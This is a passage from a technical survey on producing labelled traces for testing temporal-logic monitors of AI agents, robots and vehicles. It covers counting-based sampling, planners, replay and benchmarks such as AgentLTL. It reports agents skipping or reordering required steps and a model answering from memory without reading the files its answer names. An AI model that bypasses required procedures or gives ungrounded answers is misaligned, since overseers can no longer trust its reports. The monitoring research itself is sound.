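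Chiariello later needed violating traces as well. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) uses a program of about a dozen lines to generate 1,000 traces for each rule, half of them violating, with 15 possible activities and up to 1,000 steps. The researchers used these logs to measure how checking time grows with trace length. The labels come from their encoding of each rule, so they had to show that the encoding was right. They used the solver to search for any trace of up to 20 steps that the encoding and the rule's automaton classified differently, and found none. With three letters there are about 3.5 billion traces of 20 steps, so checking them one at a time would be impractical.

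To avoid vacuous traces, their program requires both activities of a rule to appear at least once. For the running rule, this works well on satisfying traces. It removes the 16 four-step traces without a deletion and leaves 25 in which an approval comes before a deletion. However, it also removes 15 of the 40 violating traces, all those in which the agent deletes something and never gets approval. Those are probably the most important violations for testing a guard on an email assistant.

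The table compares these restrictions. A four-step trace that first breaks the rule at step k consists of k − 1 o's, then a d, then any letters in the remaining 4 − k steps, so there are 3^(4 − k) such traces.

| First violation at | All violating traces | With an approval somewhere | Obtainable by swapping neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| step 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| step 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
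| step 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 40 | 25 | 13 |

### Giving every trace the same probability

A tester may want a random sample in which every satisfying trace of a given length is equally likely. In *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models*, Denise, Gaudel and colleagues (2006) explain a counting-based method for drawing such a sample. Choosing each step at random from the allowed letters doesn't make the traces equally likely.

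Let g_m(s) be the number of ways to continue from state s for exactly m more steps and end in an accepting state. With no steps left, g_0(s) is 1 if s accepts and 0 if it doesn't. For m > 0, g_m(s) is the sum of g_{m−1}(s′) over all letters, where s′ is the state that the letter leads to. For the running rule, this gives:

| State | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
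| q0 (undecided) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| q1 (satisfied) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| q2 (violated) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From q1, every continuation satisfies the formula, so g_m(q1) = 3^m. From q0, the letter o leaves g_{m−1}(q0) satisfying continuations, a leaves 3^{m−1} and d leaves none, so g_m(q0) = g_{m−1}(q0) + 3^{m−1}. Since g_0(q0) = 1, g_m(q0) = 1 + (1 + 3 + … + 3^{m−1}) = (3^m + 1)/2. The number of satisfying traces with n steps is therefore g_n = (3^n + 1)/2. For n = 4, this is 41 of the 81 possible traces.

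The sampler then builds a trace from left to right. In state s with m steps to go, it chooses each letter with probability g_{m−1}(s′)/g_m(s), where s′ is the state that letter leads to. The first step of a four-step trace is therefore o with probability 14/41, a with probability 27/41, and never d. If the first step is o, the second is o with probability 5/14 and a with probability 9/14.

Every satisfying trace is equally likely, with probability 1/41, because the fractions cancel. For example, the probability of "o o o o" is 14/41 × 5/14 × 2/5 × 1/2, in which each numerator cancels the next denominator. To sample violating traces, the tester swaps the accepting and rejecting states and fills in the table again. The first step is then d with probability 27/40 and o with probability 13/40.

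A walk that gives equal probability to each allowed letter produces a different result. In q0, o and a each have probability 1/2, and in q1, each of the three letters has probability 1/3.

| First approval | Number of traces | Probability of each, uniform | Probability of each, even walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 27 | 1/41 | 1/54 |
| step 2 | 9 | 1/41 | 1/36 |
| step 3 | 3 | 1/41 | 1/24 |
| step 4 | 1 | 1/41 | 1/16 |
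| never | 1 | 1/41 | 1/16 |

The even walk produces "o o o o" more than three times as often as any given trace that starts with an approval. It also raises the share of traces without a deletion from 39% to 47%. The distortion is much larger in an example by Denise and colleagues with ten possible three-step traces, where the walk gives one trace a probability of 1/2 and another only 1/32. In principle the imbalance has no limit, because the walk doesn't weight each choice by the number of continuations it allows.

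Tuning the random walk by hand doesn't necessarily make it sample traces uniformly. *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)* (Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi, 2020) gives a small circuit with seven possible traces, each four transitions long. Random inputs produce these traces with probabilities between 1/16 and 1/4, and no fixed bias in the inputs makes all seven equally likely.

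### Choosing which traces to test

Uniform sampling is easy to describe and gives every trace the same chance of being drawn, but it can produce a poor test set. Most of the sample comes from the largest groups of traces, which are rarely the most informative. Of the 40 violating traces, 27 break the rule at the first step by starting with a deletion. If a tester draws five violating traces independently, there is a 14% chance that all five start this way.

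Longer traces make this worse. With 20 steps, about two thirds of the violating traces still fail at step 1 and only about one in 29,500 fails at step 10, so uniform sampling would almost never test a late violation. Late violations matter because a real agent is more likely to read a few files before it deletes one, and a monitor has more chances to make a mistake in a long session.

Stratified sampling solves the problem by dividing the traces into groups and drawing from each group separately. The tester picks the step k of the first violation, with each step equally likely, and then draws uniformly from the traces in which the rule is first violated at step k. For the running rule, these traces consist of k − 1 o's, a d, and then random letters. The counting method still works for other rules if the sampler counts only paths that first enter the "violated" state at step k.

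Suppose a monitor misses exactly the violations at step 4 of a four-step trace. A uniform draw from the violating traces exposes the fault with probability 1/40, and a stratified draw with probability 1/4. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the tester needs 119 uniform draws but only 11 stratified ones. Drawing one trace from each of the four groups is certain to find it. The miss rate is 2.5% in the uniform sample and 25% in the stratified one. Neither estimates how often the monitor would fail in practice, because that depends on what real agents do.

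Violating traces cannot always be grouped by the position of the violation. The rule "every search is eventually followed by a citation" has no bad prefixes, so a tester could instead group its violating traces by the number of searches that still lack a citation. For satisfying traces of the running rule, grouping by the distance between the approval and the first deletion works well. This would expose a monitor that discards an approval after ten steps.

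Weights shift the sample more gently. The tester gives each transition a weight, and the probability of a trace becomes proportional to the product of its transitions' weights. The recurrence then multiplies each term by the weight of its transition. If deletions in the running example have weight 4 and the other letters have weight 1, the share of satisfying four-step traces that contain no deletion drops from 39% to 6%. With a deletion weight of 1/10, which is probably closer to ordinary office work, that share rises to 90%.

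A third approach is to cover every transition of the automaton at least once. The automaton for the running rule has nine transitions, three from each state. One trace can't cover them all, because an agent that has reached q1 can't get to q2, but two traces can. "o a o a d" covers both transitions from q0 that avoid a violation and all three from q1, and "d o a d" covers the remaining four. If every trace must have exactly four steps, the tester needs three traces, such as "a o a d", "d o a d" and "o o o o".

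These few traces catch any monitor that has the right states but a wrong transition or verdict, provided the tester compares the verdict after each step and the monitor has only one such fault. They don't catch the monitor that loses approvals after ten steps, because it has states that the rule's automaton lacks. Coverage is therefore a good minimum, and a tester can add stratified traces of realistic length. Denise and colleagues mention combining coverage with random sampling by choosing the probabilities so that the least likely state or transition becomes as likely as possible. Some testers also write trace templates by hand for cases they particularly care about.

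### When the automaton is large

For a typical rule, exact uniform sampling takes little computation. The table contains one number for each combination of state and remaining length, and the sampler computes it once, however many traces it draws. An automaton with 100 states and traces of 1,000 steps needs about 100,000 numbers. These numbers are long (3 to the power 1,000 has 478 digits), but an ordinary computer can handle them.

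Sampling gets hard when a trace has to satisfy many rules at once. Suppose there are forty files, each with its own rule that it can't be deleted until it has been approved. A sampler for traces that satisfy all forty rules has to track which files have been approved. There are 2^40 possible combinations, about a trillion, which is too many for a table with a row for each.

Chakraborty and colleagues handle large state spaces by storing the counts in decision diagrams, a compressed form that merges identical parts of a table. They keep tables only for lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, each holding the number of paths of that length between any two states. A trace of 256 transitions therefore needs eight tables. The sampler first draws the first, middle and last states of the trace, then the midpoint of each half, and keeps halving until every state is filled in. Their tool reached traces of a few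 hundred transitions and was the fastest on over 90% of the benchmarks, ahead of methods that sample solutions of a propositional formula. Decision diagrams can still become too large, and the researchers note that an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely to exist.

When several agents act side by side, their states multiply, so ten agents with 20 states each have about 10 trillion joint states. Denise and colleagues avoid building these joint states. They first draw how many steps each agent contributes, then sample a trace for each agent separately, and finally shuffle the traces together at random. The result is almost exactly uniform for long enough traces, and the computational effort depends on the largest single agent. They also extend the method to agents that share one joint action. The method doesn't help with forty rules for a single agent, because all forty automata read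 every step together.

Nondeterministic automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones, but the recurrence counts accepting paths, and a single trace may have several. For example, an automaton for "an approval happens at some point" might nondeterministically select one approval as evidence, so a trace with four approvals has four accepting paths. Over four steps, the recurrence counts 108 paths for only 65 traces, and a sampler based on it would draw "a a a a" four times as often as "a o o o".

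Counting the traces exactly is #P-hard in this case, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. However, an approximation algorithm can return a number within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count, with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the size of the automaton, the trace length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). An approximate count also makes nearly uniform sampling possible, which for a test set is as good as exactly uniform sampling. Meel, Chakraborty and Mathur (2023), in *A faster FPRAS for #NFA*, define an almost uniform generator as one that returns each trace with a probability within a factor of 1 ± ε of the uniform probability.

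The algorithms work through the automaton one trace length at a time. For each state, they keep an estimate of how many traces lead there and a small sample of those traces. When several states lead into the same one, their traces can overlap, so the algorithms have to avoid counting a trace twice. *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel and de Colnet, 2025) puts the states in a fixed order and takes each trace only from the first state that can produce it. It also extends existing samples by one letter, whereas earlier methods built every sample from scratch.

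This greatly reduced the running time. The first polynomial method, from *#NFA admits an FPRAS* (2019), takes time on the order of n¹⁷m¹⁷ε⁻¹⁴ for traces of length n and an automaton with m states. For 20 steps, 50 states and an error of 10%, that is about 10⁶⁵ operations, ignoring constants, logarithms and the confidence level. The 2023 method needs about 3 × 10²⁰. The method by Meel and de Colnet, with n²m³ε⁻² and a logarithmic factor, needs about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is feasible, but they left a practical implementation to future work. Until one exists, a tester with a nondeterministic automaton will usually do better to make it deterministic and see whether it stays small, as it does for most rules people write.

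An agent that reads two unrelated files can do so in either order, and a tester may want to count both orders as one behaviour. De Colnet, Meel and Mathur (2026), in *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages*, prove that counting behaviours exactly is #P-hard, even for deterministic automata. Sampling sequences uniformly also favours behaviours that can happen in many orders. If the only possible sequences are "abcabc", "aabbcc" and "aaaaaa", and the three letters can change places freely, the first two sequences are the same behaviour, so a uniform sampler picks that behaviour two thirds of the time. The researchers give an approximate counter and an almost uniform sampler for behaviours. Both run in polynomial time for a fixed set of actions, but the exponent of the trace length grows with the number of mutually independent actions.

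## How is a trace made executable by a software agent?

The trace "a d d d" satisfies the running rule, "no deletion before an approval", but an agent that has only one file to delete can't produce it. A formula restricts the order of the letters but doesn't specify which actions are possible, so a generator that works from the formula alone will also return sequences that no agent could carry out.

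If the test includes the labelling function, someone has to run the trace's actions to get a raw log. The trace must therefore be executable, meaning that its actions can be carried out in order from the initial state of the given environment. To predict whether a trace is executable, the tester needs an environment model, which describes which actions are possible in each state and what they change.

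Suppose the running example has one file and no backup. Deleting has the precondition that the file exists and the effect that it no longer does. Approvals and other actions are always possible. A trace can then contain at most one deletion, so 48 of the 81 four-step traces are executable.

| Four-step traces | All | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied, no deletion | 16 | 16 |
| satisfied, with a deletion | 25 | 17 |
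| first violation at step 1 | 27 | 8 |
| first violation at step 2 | 9 | 4 |
| first violation at step 3 | 3 | 2 |
| first violation at step 4 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 81 | 48 |

The environment removes 25 of the 40 violating traces but only 8 of the 41 satisfying ones. Vacuous satisfaction also becomes more common, because 16 of the 33 remaining satisfying traces (48%, up from 39%) contain no deletion. The trace "d o a d", one of the two that together covered every transition of the automaton, is no longer possible because it ends with a second deletion. The shorter trace "d o a" covers everything that can still happen after a violation.

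The agent here cannot delete the file twice, but it can call the delete tool again and get an error back. If the labelling function looks only at the tool's name, it labels this run "a d d", which the environment model rules out. The tester has to decide whether d means "the agent calls delete" or "a file disappears", and use the same meaning in the model and in the labelling function.

### Running the monitor and the environment together

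The monitor automaton keeps track of the rule, and the environment model keeps track of the file. Their product does both at once. Each of its states is a pair, and a letter is allowed only if the environment allows it, in which case both parts move. Three monitor states and two file states make six pairs, of which four are reachable:

| State | Verdict | On o, go to | On a, go to | On d, go to |
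|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, file exists (start) | undecided | q0, exists | q1, exists | q2, gone |
| q1, file exists | satisfied | q1, exists | q1, exists | q1, gone |
| q1, file gone | satisfied | q1, gone | q1, gone | impossible |
| q2, file gone | violated | q2, gone | q2, gone | impossible |

Every path from the start is an executable trace according to the model, and its final state gives the verdict. The counting method for uniform sampling works on this table unchanged and gives 33 satisfying and 15 violating four-step paths.

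Some constructions fill the "impossible" cells with an error state. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) uses two, one for illegal actions by the agent and one for illegal reactions by the environment. A tester must keep error states separate from q2, because a path to q2 is a real violation, while a path to an error state represents a sequence that can't happen. A generator that merged them would output "a d d" as an example of a violation.

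The product can also show that no violating trace is possible in an environment, which leaves nothing to test. For example, if the file system itself blocked every deletion without a recorded approval, no path would lead to q2.

### Letting a planner find the trace

The product is too large to write out for an environment with dozens of files, because each file doubles the number of states. A planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions from an initial state to a goal, computes states only as it reaches them. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi et al., 2025) defines a plan as valid if each action's precondition holds when the action is applied, the last state meets the goal, and the sequence of states satisfies all temporal constraints.

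Most planners can handle only the first two conditions. Researchers therefore usually translate the temporal rule into extra facts and effects, so that an ordinary goal about the last state expresses it. Work on such translations dates back to at least 2006. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) represents each automaton state as a fact that is true or false. A bookkeeping action updates the automaton's state, and a flag called "turn" makes the planner alternate between real actions and bookkeeping.

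Their automaton reads facts about the current state, so in the running example each action has to leave its label there. The facts "approving" and "deleting" record what the agent did last:

| Action | Possible if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| approve | turn | approving becomes true; deleting and turn become false |
| delete | turn, exists | deleting becomes true; exists, approving and turn become false |
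| other | turn | approving, deleting and turn become false |
| update | not turn | turn becomes true; if q0 and approving, q1 replaces q0; if q0 and deleting, q2 replaces q0 |

At the start, "exists", "q0" and "turn" are true. To get a satisfying trace that isn't vacuous, the tester sets the goal "q1, turn, and not exists". Deleting the file first leads to q2, from which the planner can't reach this goal. Approving first leads to q1 while the file still exists, and deleting the file then reaches the goal. The plan is approve, update, delete, update. Removing the bookkeeping updates leaves the trace "a d".

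For a violating trace, the goal is "q2 and turn", and the shortest plan gives "d". If the tester adds "approving" to this goal, the plan must end with an approval, so the planner returns "d a", which contains both events in the wrong order. Pereira and colleagues prove that the translated problem has a solution exactly when the original one does.

Some rules need no automaton. The planning language PDDL has a constraint called SometimeBefore, which matches the running rule. Mantenoglou and colleagues translate it by adding one fact, "seen", which approving makes true and deleting requires as a precondition. This is simpler than using an automaton, but every plan then satisfies the rule, so a tester can't use it to generate violations. Their method also avoids writing a separate copy of each action for every object, which makes the translated problems orders of magnitude smaller when there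 are many objects. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) also avoids the automaton for goals that refer only to the past, such as "every deletion so far had an approval at or before it".

*LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra et al., 2025), a benchmark for language models, shows why it matters how a plan fails. It takes a planning problem, adds temporal constraints that make the shortest solution longer, and uses a planner to confirm that a solution still exists. In one grid world, an agent can reach a red ball in 4 actions, but it needs 14 if it must also leave a green door locked, visit one room and get a purple box into another. Three language models proposed invalid plans. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up a box that the agent wasn't facing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to drop the box where a door was in the way, and DeepSeek's R1 ignored the constraint about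 the box.

The verifier in *LexiCon* rejects all three plans, which is right for scoring models, but a tester who wants labelled traces needs to know why each plan failed. The plans by o3 and Claude describe runs that can't happen, whereas a plan that can be executed but breaks a constraint is a usable violating trace. After a translation like the one with "seen", a broken rule looks like any other failed precondition. The tester should therefore check a plan against the original preconditions first, and then run the monitor automaton on it.

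### When the environment has a choice

So far the agent could approve whenever the plan needed it, but in practice the user approves and may refuse. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions that works if the environment reacts as predicted, while a strategy chooses each action based on what has happened so far. A more demanding kind of strategy has to succeed whatever the environment does. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) treats this as a game in which the agent acts, the environment reacts, and both must obey preconditions.

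Suppose the agent can ask for approval and the user answers yes or no. The sequence "ask, yes, delete" is executable and satisfies the rule. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to check whether the agent has a strategy that guarantees an approved deletion. The computation starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state in which some action of the agent leads into the set for every possible reaction.

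Here the goal is "q1, file gone". The first round adds "q1, file exists", because deleting always works there. The computation then stops without adding the start state, because asking there may produce a "no", which changes nothing, and deleting leads to q2. So no strategy guarantees reaching the goal from the start state, though the agent could satisfy the rule alone by never deleting anything.

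Deciding whether a winning strategy exists takes, in the worst case, doubly exponential time in the size of the formula. The environment is usually much larger than the goal, so De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu don't write it as a formula. They also compute best-effort strategies for cases where success can't be guaranteed. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds against all the same environment behaviours and at least one more. For example, asking before deleting is a best-effort strategy even though the user may refuse. If every possible answer has some chance each time, asking until the user agrees will eventually work. Planning researchers call this a strong-cyclic solution.

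A tester usually needs only a plan to generate a single test trace, because the tester controls the environment and can script the "yes". The tester must store the scripted answer with the trace, or a later run may go differently. A strategy is worth the extra computation when the tester wants a reference agent that can handle a simulated user or tools that sometimes fail. Each run of that agent may produce a different trace, and the monitor automaton labels each one.

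### Replay as the final test

A planner can guarantee only that a trace is executable in the environment model, which may be wrong, so the final test is to replay the trace with the real tools. The tester resets a copy of the environment, runs the actions in order, checks that each one succeeds, and compares the resulting state with the model's prediction. In the running example, every replay needs a fresh copy because nobody can restore the file. The tester should then recompute the label from what actually happened in the replay.

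In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that finding a plan doesn't guarantee it can be executed. They tested 18 language models, now dated, on household tasks in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. One task was to write the preconditions and effects of actions. On BEHAVIOR, the descriptions by OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69.5% for agreement with human experts' descriptions, but a planner using them found a plan in 89% of cases. Models tended to leave out preconditions about the state of objects and to add effects that didn't occur. Both errors make planning look easier than it is, and the researchers note that the resulting plans may not work in the actual environment.

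They also had the models write action sequences, ran them in the simulator, and sorted the failures by type. The rates below are for the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, and the examples show what each type of failure would look like in an assistant that handles files.

| Failure | Example with files | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| output can't be parsed | the call has a missing bracket | 0% | 0% |
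| hallucination | the agent names a file that never existed | 1% | 0% |
| wrong number of arguments | the agent calls delete without a file name | 0% | 0% |
| wrong order | the agent deletes a file and then reads it | 9% | 0% |
| missing step | the agent opens a file without unlocking its folder | 36% | 6% |
| unsuitable object | the agent tries to run a photograph as a program | 1% | 2% |
| additional step | the agent unlocks a folder that is already open | 0% | 3% |

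GPT-4o's sequences ran to the end in 53% of tasks and o1-preview's in 91%. "Wrong order" in this table means that the simulator refused the action. A premature deletion breaks a temporal rule but runs without any error, so a monitor is needed to detect it.

Missing steps are also the most likely fault in a trace generated from a formula. The rule in the running example covers only approvals and deletions, but a real tool may require a login first. A tester can add the missing steps to the trace as o's, but has to recompute the label if the rule contains "next".

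Even an exhaustive check of a model can't replace execution. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model checker to verify how several language-model agents would coordinate, but 8.8% of the monitored runs still deadlocked because agents didn't follow the verified order of steps. For robots and vehicles, a replay also needs simulated physics.

### Reading the rules off a trace

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) starts with a trace and derives the rules from it, whereas all the methods so far start with a rule and look for a trace. A program carries out a known procedure and records what it does as the gold trace. The trace is executable because the program has already executed it, so nobody has to write an environment model or run a planner.

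Their benchmark has eight tools that do simple integer arithmetic. Most have uninformative names such as tool_b, so that a model can't guess the procedure from them. The twelve templates, each a type of procedure, cover patterns that are common in agent work:

- Two are sequential: repeat a call until a total reaches a target, or choose the next tool by the size of the last result.
- Three process every item of a list, with the same call for all items, a choice between two tools, or an extra call for some items.
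- One has a loop inside a loop.
- One lets a tool set the number of rounds and then chooses a tool in each round.
- Five are composites, such as nested loops with choices inside or a search through a graph.

A template, one of five difficulty levels and a random seed determine an instance. The generator writes the numbers into a prompt, runs the procedure, and stores the gold trace, the expected answer and the rules. Gold traces have 2 to 50 tool calls.

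One easy instance shows how this works. The agent fetches a list and gets 8, 2 and 46. It calls tool_b once for each number, with 0 as the second argument. Since tool_b computes (i × j + 11) mod 100, the result is 11 each time. Then tool_d adds the three results to get 33. The rules come in six layers, and for this trace they would look roughly like this:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight | Rule for the example |
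|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | right branch taken, wrong one avoided | 2.0 | none, since there is no branch |
| L2 | arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 | the list tool receives the seed, 42 |
| L3 | the whole sequence of tools | 4.0 | list tool, tool_b three times, tool_d |
| L4 | order of individual pairs of calls | 3.0 | the first tool_b comes before tool_d |
| L5 | number of calls | 3.0 | exactly three calls to tool_b |
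| L6 | all arguments, including computed ones | 1.0 | tool_d receives 11, 11 and 11 |

The compliance score is C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules). In one instance the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that breaks only the L3 rule scores 1 − 4/46.5, or about 0.91. Computed arguments get little weight because one early arithmetic error can make all later arguments wrong. The three layers for order and number of calls account for about 73% of the weight.

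Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models with 360 runs each, then repeated the runs with "block-and-warn" enforcement. A monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.

| Model | Correct answers | Whole sequence (L3) | Number of calls (L5) | Compliance | Correct answers, enforced | Compliance, enforced |
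|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 98.3% | 0.909 | 84.2% | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 95.0% | 0.735 | 71.1% | 0.823 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 93.2% | 0.831 | 76.7% | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 11.9% | 86.4% | 0.596 | 78.6% | 0.867 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 29.2% | 94.3% | 0.789 | 91.1% | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 88.9% | 0.874 | 40.3% | 0.829 |
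| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.617 | 30.0% | 0.717 |

The whole-sequence rule was the hardest for every model. Models with high compliance often didn't have similarly high accuracy, and the reverse was also true. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance but answered fewer than half the tasks correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered nearly all of them correctly but usually performed steps out of order.

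### Do such rules penalise other correct runs?

Agents do reach correct answers without following the gold sequence, and probably often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of its runs but followed the gold sequence in only 15.3%, so at least 79% of its runs reached the right answer in some other way.

Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of these failures to shortcuts, such as sending several calls at once instead of one after another, or skipping calls altogether. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly made the right calls with the right inputs, but in a different order or grouping. It passed 95% of the checks on the number of calls and 96% of those on exact arguments, so skipping can't be the main explanation for its failures. In the example above, the three calls to tool_b don't depend on each other, so an agent that sends them together gets the same result.

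Whether that counts as a fault depends on whether the task requires the order. A clinic, for example, may have to finish one patient's checks before starting the next, and an agent that ignores this order is at fault even if its answer is correct. But a program that loops over a list has to process the items in some order, and a rule derived from its trace doesn't show whether the task requires that order.

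The running example shows how strict such rules can be. Suppose the gold trace is "o a d", in which the agent reads a file, gets approval and deletes the file. Of the 17 executable four-step traces with an approved deletion, only 6 contain o, a and d in that order. The rule for the whole sequence rejects the other 11, including "a o d o", where the agent reads the file after the approval instead of before it. If the rules also fix the number of calls, no four-step trace passes.

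Pairwise rules can also reject safe traces. In AgentLTL, "approve before delete" is false if either call is missing, so it rejects the 16 traces in which the agent deletes nothing. The safety rule (¬d) W a accepts all of them. Rules derived from a gold trace require the agent to do the job that the trace demonstrates.

Enforcing these rules raised average correctness by 1.9 percentage points, but only because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models gave fewer correct answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correctness fell from 94.4% to 71.1% while its compliance rose. At least for that model, the monitor was interrupting runs that would mostly have succeeded.

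The rules worked better as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 examples with a reward that combined the compliance score (half), correctness (a quarter) and similarity to the gold trace (a quarter). On the full benchmark, its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775. The similarity term still penalizes harmless variation. If the agent calls tool_b for 2 before 8, both calls have the right tool but the wrong argument, and each adds 0.5 to the distance. The total distance of 1 lowers the similarity reward from 1 to e⁻¹, about 0.37, although the answer is still 33.

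A tester can loosen the rules by collecting several correct runs and keeping only the orderings they share. The run "o a d" puts o before a, o before d, and a before d. A second correct run, "a o d", removes the first of these orderings, and a third, "a d o", removes the second, leaving only "approval before deletion". The procedure's data flow can also show which orderings are required. tool_d has to come after the calls to tool_b because it uses their results, and no other order is required.

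The alternative is to write the rule from its purpose instead of deriving it from a trace. Elkoussy and Perez did this in a separate experiment, in which models had to find where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. The rule was that every file, function or class named in the answer must appear in something the agent had read. An agent can satisfy it by reading the files in any order. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those answers satisfied the rule, which suggests that the model was relying on memory. A stricter prompt produced more answers that satisfied the rule, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which satisfy it only because they name no files.

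## How are safety-labelled traces generated for robots and vehicles?

Suppose a robot has to close a jar of beans and carry it to another spot on the table. One safety rule is that the jar must stay on the table until it is closed. This rule has the same form as "no deletion before an approval", with lifting in place of deletion and closing in place of approval. But the robot's log records joint angles, object positions and contacts many times per second, not calls named "lift" or "close", so the labelling function has to compute both propositions from these numbers.

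The tester also has less control over what happens. A delete command reliably removes a file, but a gripper that closes around a jar may slip. A label taken from the plan may therefore be wrong, so the tester has to check what happened in the run.

### From positions and contacts to propositions

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the jar rule in a benchmark for simulated robot arms. It defines most propositions by thresholds on the simulator's data. An object counts as upright if it tilts by less than 45° or 30°, depending on the task, or less than 15° if it holds a liquid. A container counts as having spilled if it has lost more than 15% of its simulated liquid particles. The labels are exact only relative to these thresholds, so a run in which a cup loses 14% of its liquid satisfies "never spill".

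Measurements can also jump for a single step. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate scenes in which a car brakes hard. Jitter in the generated motion triggered a single-step threshold, so they require the deceleration to stay above 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, or four steps. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses similar waiting periods for robot arms.

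Waiting periods complicate labels for single steps. Zeng and colleagues label braking as starting at the first of the four steps, but a live monitor can't confirm it until the fourth, 0.3 seconds later. A tester who compares the monitor's output with the labels step by step has to allow for this delay.

### Checking the label after the run

A plan for a car or a robot arm only roughly describes the motion, and much can change when it is run. In the overtaking scenario in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), a car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, pulls out to the left, passes it, and returns to the lane 5 to 10 metres ahead. A solver first plans this on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide, with cars that change speed instantly. A motion planner then looks for trajectories through the planned positions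 that a car could physically drive, and a simulator runs them. A monitor built from the same specification as the plan checks the recorded run. If the run doesn't comply, the program rejects it and makes a new plan.

All 70 runs, ten for each of seven specifications, complied. They were very similar because the solver usually made a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. The researchers then drew starting distances and other parameters at random and tried to generate 50 runs for each specification. These runs varied much more, but some did not comply, and other attempts timed out. The plans behind the non-compliant runs did satisfy the specification, so a label copied from the plan would have been wrong.

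Repeating a run doesn't necessarily reproduce its trace. Peng and colleagues started the same scenario twice from the same simulator state and random seed. The first camera images differed in 39% of their pixels because the renderer isn't exactly reproducible. The robot acts on these images, so the two runs diverged and ended after different numbers of steps. Because the starting state and seed aren't enough to recover the trace, a tester should store the recorded states along with the label.

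### Creating the situation that a driving rule is about

A tester checking a particular driving program can only arrange the circumstances, because the program controls the car. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates these circumstances from the rule being tested. One rule for overtaking says that if the car is behind a bicycle at a safe distance and later in front of it, it must keep a safe distance until it has passed. The "if" part is the precondition and the rest is the postcondition. A car that never overtakes satisfies the rule vacuously, so STADA generates circumstances meant to make the precondition true, and the monitor checks the postcondition.

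STADA first lists the distinct ways to meet the precondition. It splits every "A or B" into three mutually exclusive cases: only A, only B, or both. Negated conditions can also produce many cases. For example, one precondition is that the car starts following another car too closely, which means that three conditions (too close, in the same lane, behind) are not all true at one step but are all true at the next. At least one condition is false in seven of the eight possible combinations, so there are seven possible starting points.

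STADA represents each case as a relational graph whose nodes are objects, such as cars and lanes, and whose edges are relations, such as "behind". Each edge is labelled with the time at which the relation must hold, such as "at the start" or "eventually". The tester limits the number of objects of each type to keep the list of cases finite. STADA removes duplicate graphs and contradictory ones, such as a graph in which a car is both ahead of and behind another.

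For each graph, STADA builds a starting scene. It translates the relations that must hold at the start into constraints in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. For example, "near" becomes a distance between 10 and 16 metres. It then picks destinations that fit the graph, computes several short routes to them, and selects routes that are far apart on average so that the runs differ.

The runs take place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving program under test receives only a route. STADA has more control over the other vehicles, so it slows down those ahead of the tested car and speeds up those behind it to keep them close enough to interact. After each run, STADA checks the recorded trace against the formula.

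Saha and colleagues tested eight rules from Virginia's traffic law, plus a relaxed version of one of them, on two driving programs, Interfuser and Transfuser++. They built two scenes for each graph and used two sets of routes in each scene, which made 80 runs for the eight original rules. They compared STADA with three baselines. The first placed the same number of vehicles at random, and the second placed ten times as many. The third, ScenicNL, had a language model write the scene from an English description, but only three of its eight programs compiled.

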